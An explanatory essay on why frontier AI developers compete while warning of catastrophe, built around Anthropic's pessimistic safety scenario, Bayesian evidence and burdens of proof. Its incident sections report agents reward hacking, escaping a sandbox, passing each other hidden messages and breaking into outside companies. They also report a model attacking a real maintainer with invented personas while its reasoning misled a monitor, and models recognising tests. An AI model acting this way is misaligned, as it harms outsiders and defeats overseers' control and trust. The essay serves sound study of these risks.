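# Acting on pessimistic AI risk scenarios while competing at the technological frontier

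## Why companies build a technology they call dangerous

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that these systems could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building them in competition with one another and with a group of Chinese developers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has stated this position most explicitly. Its leaders think that having a careful company at the front makes the total risk smaller than it would otherwise be. Its main American rivals are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that the leaders of all four companies endorsed slower progress within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Ten weeks later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a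 stronger model.

### What a frontier model is and what it takes to train one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays, and a model that qualified two years ago usually no longer does. The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of about 126. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174.

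*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict an enormous body of text, which amounts to compressing the information it contains. In reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. The model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave like a helpful assistant during this second stage.

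Both stages require more computing power than most organisations can afford. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels the second figure speculative. Newer models do not always use more. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many of them far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That figure excludes the experiments before a training run and the hardware that serves customers afterwards, so national totals better indicate the cost of competing. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. By Bogaart and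 colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

### Misuse, loss of control and alignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes with an AI system. Loss of control is harm that the system itself causes by pursuing goals nobody gave it, when its developers cannot easily stop it. Two computer break-ins from 2026 illustrate the difference.

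Researchers at Epoch AI asked GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to attack recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test. It built working attacks on six of them for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, Bogaart and colleagues report. A criminal could misuse the model by asking it for the same attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a sealed test environment, gone online and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had asked them to do this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

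Misuse and loss of control call for different work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put around a model and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. The distinction also affects how much a promise of restraint reduces risk. A company that declines to sell a model removes most of the opportunities for misuse, but it can still lose control of the model before any release, as OpenAI's agents showed when they got out during a test.

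Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check it. The unchecked cases are the hard part, because developers train systems by rewarding results they can score, and a system may learn to get the score by any method that works. That seems to be roughly what happened in the July incident. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

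### Recursive self-improvement and speed

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the extreme case, each model builds its successor without human involvement.

When AI speeds up AI research, the pace of development becomes a safety question. Suppose a safety team needs three months to examine a new model properly. If a new generation arrives once a year, the team has nine months to spare. If AI does the research and a new generation arrives within two months, each model is out of date before the team finishes examining it. AI can speed up safety work too, so the outcome depends on whether safety or capability gains more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that capability is gaining more. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and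 that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

Outsiders have trouble telling how much AI is speeding up AI research. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. That share doesn't measure acceleration, since researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for hardware and interpret results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes more direct indicators: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where the computing power goes. METR, an independent evaluation group, has studied the question from both outside and inside the labs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*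 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an inside view, based on a high level of access to the company. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Competition between the companies therefore limits what the public can learn about how fast they are moving, and anyone judging Amodei's claim must take much of it on trust.

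### Who the competitors are and how far apart they stand

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet, makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Many of their strongest models have open weights, which means the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

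Leads among the American companies are small and short-lived. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. It had 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and eight more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 was no longer in the top three, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led, GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points, one more than Opus 5.5. The companies were also close together on Epoch AI's index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points and the joint leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had 169 each.

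Which company is ahead can depend on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design, finance and law. xAI is harder to rank because its August score comes from an older version of Artificial Analysis' index and cannot be compared with scores on the newer one. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Grok 4.6 at 61, two points behind the leading Claude model. Public rankings also omit models that companies have not released. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three such models, and 机器之心 describes the latest, from November, as clearly stronger than Fable 5.2. Still, the autumn's results suggest that an American developer that made no progress for three months should expect at least one domestic rival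 to pass it.

The gap between the United States and China is larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous analyst, distinguishes two ways of measuring it. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. The essay put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its central estimates of the time between Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest announced model, and a Chinese equivalent were almost nine months. The forward-looking gap is a forecast and much less certain, but a company considering stopping should care more about it, because it estimates how long a leader can stand still before the follower catches up.

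Late-2026 readings of the backward-looking gap mostly fall between three and seven months:

- On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. It widens by a day every day until the next release, so a single reading can mislead.
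- In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed ones in October.
- Over the longer run, in data that reach to December 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

Measures in points or percentages can make the same gap look trivial. The Next Web reports a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that most of it relied on private questions or held-out answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, but the revision also added harder scientific tasks, which could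 explain part of the change.

Amodei treats these months as the limit on how much American companies can slow down. Berkowitz quotes him as arguing that if the companies together slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead.

### The debate over slowing down, 2023 to 2026

- 8 March 2023: Anthropic publishes its strategy document, *Core Views on AI Safety*, which plans for three scenarios, including a pessimistic one in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe.
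- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter that asks all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic becomes the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, by Axios' account.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI pauses parts of its frontier-model development after its agents break into Hugging Face, as Axios reported.
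- Summer 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agree in public the same day.
- November 2026: Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

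### The companies' reasons, and three questions

Amodei's case for building AI starts with its benefits. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that abstaining would deprive people of those cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In the November sequel, he adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. He believes it can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also concedes that a careful company influences its rivals most when it leads, but that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

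People who agree on how dangerous AI is do not all accept the case for building it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about how serious the danger is, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed. Their disagreement, which Axios reported, appears to be about what a person or company should do about the risk while others carry on, rather than about how large the risk is.

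Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that their appeals were an attempt to capture the regulators. If the warnings are insincere, that largely explains why the companies keep building the technology. If even some of the warnings are sincere, three questions remain. What must a developer do to take a pessimistic outcome seriously before anyone knows whether it is true? Can it do that and still compete at the frontier, when it may lose its place after a few months' delay? And since the employees who signed the letter hold that no lab can risk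 slowing down alone, how much would change if the labs, or their governments, could slow down together?

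## What a pessimistic scenario is and how one would recognise it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divides it into three scenarios. Anthropic mentions a further "near-pessimistic" case only where it explains how it would respond.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic said it would do |
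|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely enough, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to helping policymakers with problems such as shifts in power. |
| Intermediate | A catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread those methods. |
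| Near-pessimistic | Researchers can make AI safe only if capability progress halts while they work. | Help direct collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or choose its values, so nobody should build one. | Gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can stop development. |

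The existing techniques Anthropic had in mind in 2023 were reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. In Constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers.

Anthropic did not define the near-pessimistic case, so the description in the table is inferred from the response Anthropic proposed. In both of the more pessimistic cases the immediate step is to stop development, but they differ in whether it can ever resume. People living through one of them would struggle to tell which it was, because twenty years of failed alignment research would be consistent with both a problem that takes thirty years to solve and one that has no solution.

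### Likely catastrophe, hard alignment and impossible alignment

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can align very capable systems. This is a technical claim, and it differs from saying that catastrophe is likely, which also depends on what people do. Governments could prevent a catastrophe by banning the technology even if alignment is impossible, while a rush by companies could cause one if alignment is merely difficult.

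Suppose someone gives the pessimistic scenario a 10% chance and expects governments to stop development in half of those worlds. In the other 90%, alignment is solvable, but hurried developers fail to solve it one time in ten. The total risk of catastrophe is 5% plus 9%, or 14%, and most of it comes from worlds in which more care or more time would have prevented the catastrophe. Evan Hubinger has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone, but we can't infer from that alone how likely Hubinger thinks the pessimistic scenario is. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would also be consistent with an intermediate world.

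"Very hard" is also a weaker claim than "impossible", though the two can have the same result. If a solution takes thirty years of research and the systems that require it are built in three, a developer that doesn't slow down will fail as surely as if none existed. The difficulty of alignment therefore matters only relative to how fast capabilities grow.

### Why the worst case can look like the best

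Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. This could happen through concealment, because a system that has its own goals, and understands that people can still retrain it or switch it off, has a reason to behave well until they can't. Researchers call such a system deceptively aligned. The resemblance could also arise without deception, because today's training methods depend on people, or on tools people trust, to tell good work from bad. Those methods could work well for years and then fail when the systems start producing work that nobody can judge.

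Anthropic expected its own research to produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests. It wrote that such results could indicate either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much a passed test should reassure anyone, but it requires a starting estimate of how likely the pessimistic scenario is. In the online discussion of the 2023 document, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure, but said that views inside the company averaged out to something like a uniform spread over the possibilities, and mentioned a chance of about 33% for the pessimistic scenario.

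Take 300 possible worlds, then, of which 100 are pessimistic. Assume that a model passes every safety test with probability 0.9 in a pessimistic world, because the tests mostly miss the problem, and with probability 0.99 in any other world. The model passes in 90 of the pessimistic worlds and 198 of the others. Someone who sees a clean result is in one of those 288 worlds, and the chance that it is a pessimistic one is

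90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 31%.

The clean result has lowered the estimate by about two percentage points. If the tests were much better, and a model in a pessimistic world passed with probability only 0.2, the estimate would be 20 ÷ (20 + 198), or about 9%. To lower it to 1%, the tests would have to catch the problem in 98 of the 100 pessimistic worlds. These probabilities are all invented, but they show that the effect of a clean result depends on how much less often a model would pass in a pessimistic world than in any other.

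Running more tests helps less than one might expect. Ten independent tests of the weaker sort would lower the estimate from 33% to about 16%, but the tests are unlikely to be independent, because a model that detects one will probably detect similar ones.

The starting figure is also uncertain. One critic in the discussion objected that a uniform spread lets Anthropic justify building larger models whatever anyone argues, because it can always appeal to a different possible world. The figure also depends on how one divides the spectrum. If near-pessimistic counts as a separate scenario, a uniform spread gives each scenario a quarter, and a clean result on the weaker tests lowers the pessimistic scenario to 23%. A clean result on weak tests changes little from either starting point.

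Researchers have several ideas for better tests. In the same discussion, the Anthropic employee suggested that a model might try to deceive people before it could do so well, so that they could catch the clumsy early attempts. Researchers could also give small models a fault on purpose and study it, or weaken the supervision of a harmless model and watch what develops. The company also made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network computes by examining its insides. Anthropic thought that telling the best worlds from the worst was nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult" by this one. (Whether such work needs frontier models is a separate dispute.)

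Early attempts at deception can be caught only if dangerous abilities develop gradually. A critic in the discussion pointed out that models had gone from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so about 80% of the time after a slight increase in size. If skill at deception improved that abruptly, there would be no period of clumsy attempts to catch. The Anthropic employee replied that most abrupt changes had come with roughly tenfold increases in computing power, but didn't rule out faster ones. Another commenter expected a slow drift into failure with no sudden sign, and wanted a theoretical explanation of why a safety method should work before anyone relied on its test record. Nobody has such a theory for current systems, so the debate has to rely on observed behaviour.

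### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to an internal OpenAI research model. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents seldom gave up on an exercise, and they found a way to leave one another messages and share what they discovered. Of the exercises they discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

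METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those messages meant.

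Some findings are less alarming. Greenblatt writes that the agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

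The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

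The test conditions made this more likely. UK AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. But UK AISI adds that the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Mythos 5 may have attacked the maintainer because it took them for part of the simulation, as its written reasoning often stated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for the institute by replaying the episode in a simulator with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every run they observed.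 When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers concluded that the model was probably engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They caution that much of their evidence comes from the model's own text, which they cannot verify.

Anthropic reached a similar view about four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In July it had reported that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After closer study, it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. Mythos 5's reasoning was persuasive enough that one of the company's new automatic monitors, run on the transcript afterwards, would have missed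 the attack. If a model's false account of its situation can mislead a monitor, such monitors will often report no problem in a pessimistic world.

Tests before release had given Anthropic no warning of misalignment this severe. Something similar had happened with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only during that use. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such cases across all the major AI developers.

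Nobody in these incidents permanently lost control of an AI system, and the agents' capabilities limited what they did. Amodei therefore considers misalignment and capability separately. He argues that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's hardware. This is a forecast about capability, since the misalignment it assumes has already occurred.

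The incidents are strong evidence against the optimistic scenario, in which existing techniques largely suffice, but much weaker evidence for choosing between the intermediate and pessimistic ones. For example, if each scenario starts with a one-third chance, and incidents this serious had a probability of 0.1 in an optimistic world and 0.8 in either of the others, the optimistic scenario falls to about 6% after the incidents and the other two rise to about 47% each. The pessimistic scenario gains 14 points only because the optimistic one has become less likely. Distinguishing between the remaining two requires knowing whether developers can fix what went wrong.

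### Newer models and the tests they recognise

By some measures they are fixing it. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs. Among later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 tried in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the incidents had declined over time across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it further. In an intermediate world, one would expect such a fault to respond to training.

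By contrast, OpenAI's later models attempted delivery more often. In the institute's exercises, GPT-5.5 never attempted it, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. GPT-5.5 may have held back partly because it lacked the skill, since the grounds for stopping in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles rather than the harm.

The improvement at Anthropic is also hard to interpret, because the better-behaved models are more likely to notice that someone is testing them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot say with confidence whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) had reported the same difficulty a year earlier, after researchers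 at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. In tests, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but it also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself made covert action less likely.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, so the 32% could overstate what it would do on a real network.

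Results also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5. The same two newer models scored 1% and 0.3% in the institute's exercises. The two groups did not count exactly the same actions, but the gap is so wide that neither figure should be taken to show how the models behave in general. In both tests, the newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5. This is some evidence for an intermediate world, and it would be much stronger evidence if the newer models could not tell when they are being tested.

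### How likely people think it is

Several Anthropic researchers publicly gave their views on AI risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports both statements alongside Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and notes that outsiders cannot check them. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) says that Hubinger was talking about future systems and called the current risks low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that other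 leading researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

Even leading experts disagree widely about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for the work on neural networks that modern AI builds on. The JLW Newsletter (2026) gives their estimates of the risk as 10–20% for Hinton, about 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's covers the death of all humans within ten years, while others use "catastrophe" or "doom" more loosely and set no date. None of them, including Hubinger's, is an estimate of how likely the pessimistic scenario is.

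Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to asserting that scenario outright. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand what they have grown. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, but many different goals can produce that behaviour, so a system will probably end up with goals nobody chose. A superintelligent system would pursue those goals with resources that people need to live, and it would win any conflict. The recognition problem recurs here, because developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

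Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about any superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's. They don't claim that alignment is impossible in principle, which puts them nearer to the near-pessimistic scenario than to the pessimistic one. They want a worldwide halt, though, and what they ask of developers now is the same under both scenarios.

Amodei challenged the argument about goals in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He writes that models do not single-mindedly pursue one narrow aim, because they take on a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. Yudkowsky answered that the number of goals makes no difference, since a system with a hundred strange goals would leave people no better off than a system with one.

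The 2026 incidents offer some support for each side. OpenAI trained agents to get high scores, and they broke into other companies to get them. This is the kind of gap between training and intention that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Some of those agents stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and credentials for the group. Anthropic, however, found that its models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercises. Their behaviour was reckless but showed no hidden goal, though a deceptively aligned model would avoid showing one.

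People who think the risk is small dispute earlier steps. Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence alone. The Hugging Face incident makes this less reassuring. OpenAI's agents had no apparent urge to dominate, yet they seized access to other people's systems because it was useful for passing a test.

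In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They expect organisations to confirm that a system works reliably in minor roles before giving it power over important ones. The incidents are evidence against part of this argument, because the agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had given them a role. But the argument also describes how a careful organisation behaves, and both OpenAI and the institute tightened their controls afterwards.

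Narayanan and Kapoor have also objected to the probabilities themselves. There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to calculate a rate, and no accepted theory from which to derive one, so they regard every such figure as a personal judgement that should carry little weight in policy. The objection applies equally to the one-third in the Bayesian example, Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's 0.01%, so it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

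## Acting as though the pessimistic scenario may be true

A developer that can't tell which scenario it is in still has to decide what to build next. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a precautionary default for that situation. It warned that signs of a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

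The word "may" allows a strict and a loose reading. On the strict reading, a developer does whatever it would do if it knew the scenario were real, which is to stop building very advanced AI. Anthropic can't have meant that, since it warns in the same document against "excessive caution" that would leave safety-minded researchers far behind the frontier. On the loose reading, a developer only has to keep the possibility in mind and do what seems best. That requires no sacrifice, and any company could claim to do it. The rule would have more content if it specified who has to prove what.

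### A burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so the defendant goes free if the evidence leaves reasonable doubt. With a new drug the manufacturer bears it, so the drug stays off the market until trials show that it is safe enough. The precautionary default treats advanced AI like a new drug, so doubt about its safety counts against going ahead.

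How much evidence this takes depends on the starting probability and how low it has to go. Someone who gives the pessimistic scenario a one in three chance and wants to lower that to below 5% needs evidence that is 9.5 times as likely in other scenarios as in the pessimistic one. Getting below 1% takes a factor of about 50. If models pass a test 90% of the time in the pessimistic scenario and 99% of the time in the others, a pass provides a factor of 1.1.

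Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put the burden of proof on the pessimistic case. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but only on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". That passage is about regulation, which can backfire, while the 2023 rule was about Anthropic's own conduct, so the two don't flatly contradict each other. But in November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement does concern the company's conduct, and it puts the burden of proof in the same place, because being unsure whether AI can be built safely would not be enough to make Anthropic stop.

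### How the default differs from similar ideas

People who handle firearms learn to treat every gun as loaded, even though they don't believe every gun is. This makes sense because wrongly assuming a gun is empty can kill someone, while wrongly assuming it is loaded does almost no harm. Similarly, a developer can act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true while giving it a 5% probability. The comparison is limited because a developer's caution can be very expensive.

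Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. A developer who followed it would ignore any evidence short of certainty, whereas the default no longer applies once the evidence is good enough. Maximin is also useless in a race, because the worst outcome of either choice is that everyone dies, from the company's own system if it builds one or from a rival's if it abstains.

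The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't assign the burden of proof, but stronger versions put that burden on whoever proposes the risky activity. Anthropic's default belongs with the stronger versions, though it covers only one hypothesis and the company imposed it on itself. In the online discussion of Anthropic's document, one commenter went much further, arguing that nobody should build very advanced AI unless the optimistic scenario was obviously, or almost obviously, true.

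Someone who maximises expected value weights the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probability and picks the option with the highest total. In principle this makes a default unnecessary, since a 10% danger already gets a tenth of the weight. But a company whose revenue depends on its next model has a reason to settle on a low probability, and it can get there without dishonesty by questioning only the unwelcome evidence. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that when several competing developers make reasonable estimates with some random error, the ones whose errors are optimistic will take the risk. Each should therefore want more evidence than it would if it were deciding alone.

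Anthropic also takes what it calls a portfolio approach to research, running projects suited to each scenario but concentrating on the scenarios where work is most likely to change the outcome. An Anthropic employee said the company was for the moment more invested in the optimistic scenarios, because effort there might raise the chance of things going well from, say, 20% to 30%. A company can sensibly assign researchers this way, but it shouldn't assume the pessimistic scenario is false when it decides what is safe to build.

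### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a developer can train a more capable model now, or wait a year and use the time to find out whether it is in a pessimistic world. Waiting is worth its cost when

p × q × s × L > c.

Here p is the probability of the pessimistic scenario, and q is the probability that waiting reveals the scenario and people heed the finding, given that the scenario holds. s is the share of total catastrophic risk that disappears if this one developer holds back. L is the loss from a catastrophe, and c is the loss from waiting. Only the ratio of L to c matters, so we can set c to 1.

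Suppose p = 1/3, q = 0.2 and L = 100. A developer with no rivals has s = 1, because nobody else will build the system if it doesn't. Its expected gain from waiting is 1/3 × 0.2 × 1 × 100, or about 6.7, which is more than the 1 it loses by waiting, so it should wait. A developer with many rivals might have s = 0.05, which reduces the expected gain to about 0.33. That is less than the loss of 1, so it should not wait.

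The two developers fully agree about the danger. The precautionary default prevents both from treating p as zero before the evidence is in, but it doesn't affect s, so it alone can't settle whether to compete. In the second case the product equals p, so even a developer certain of being in a pessimistic world would only break even by waiting.

With L = 100, the developer should wait if s is above 0.15. With s = 0.05, it should wait if L is above 300. If s is negative, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead, waiting does harm, and a larger L increases the harm. During the wait, s might rise if the developer's findings persuaded its rivals to stop too.

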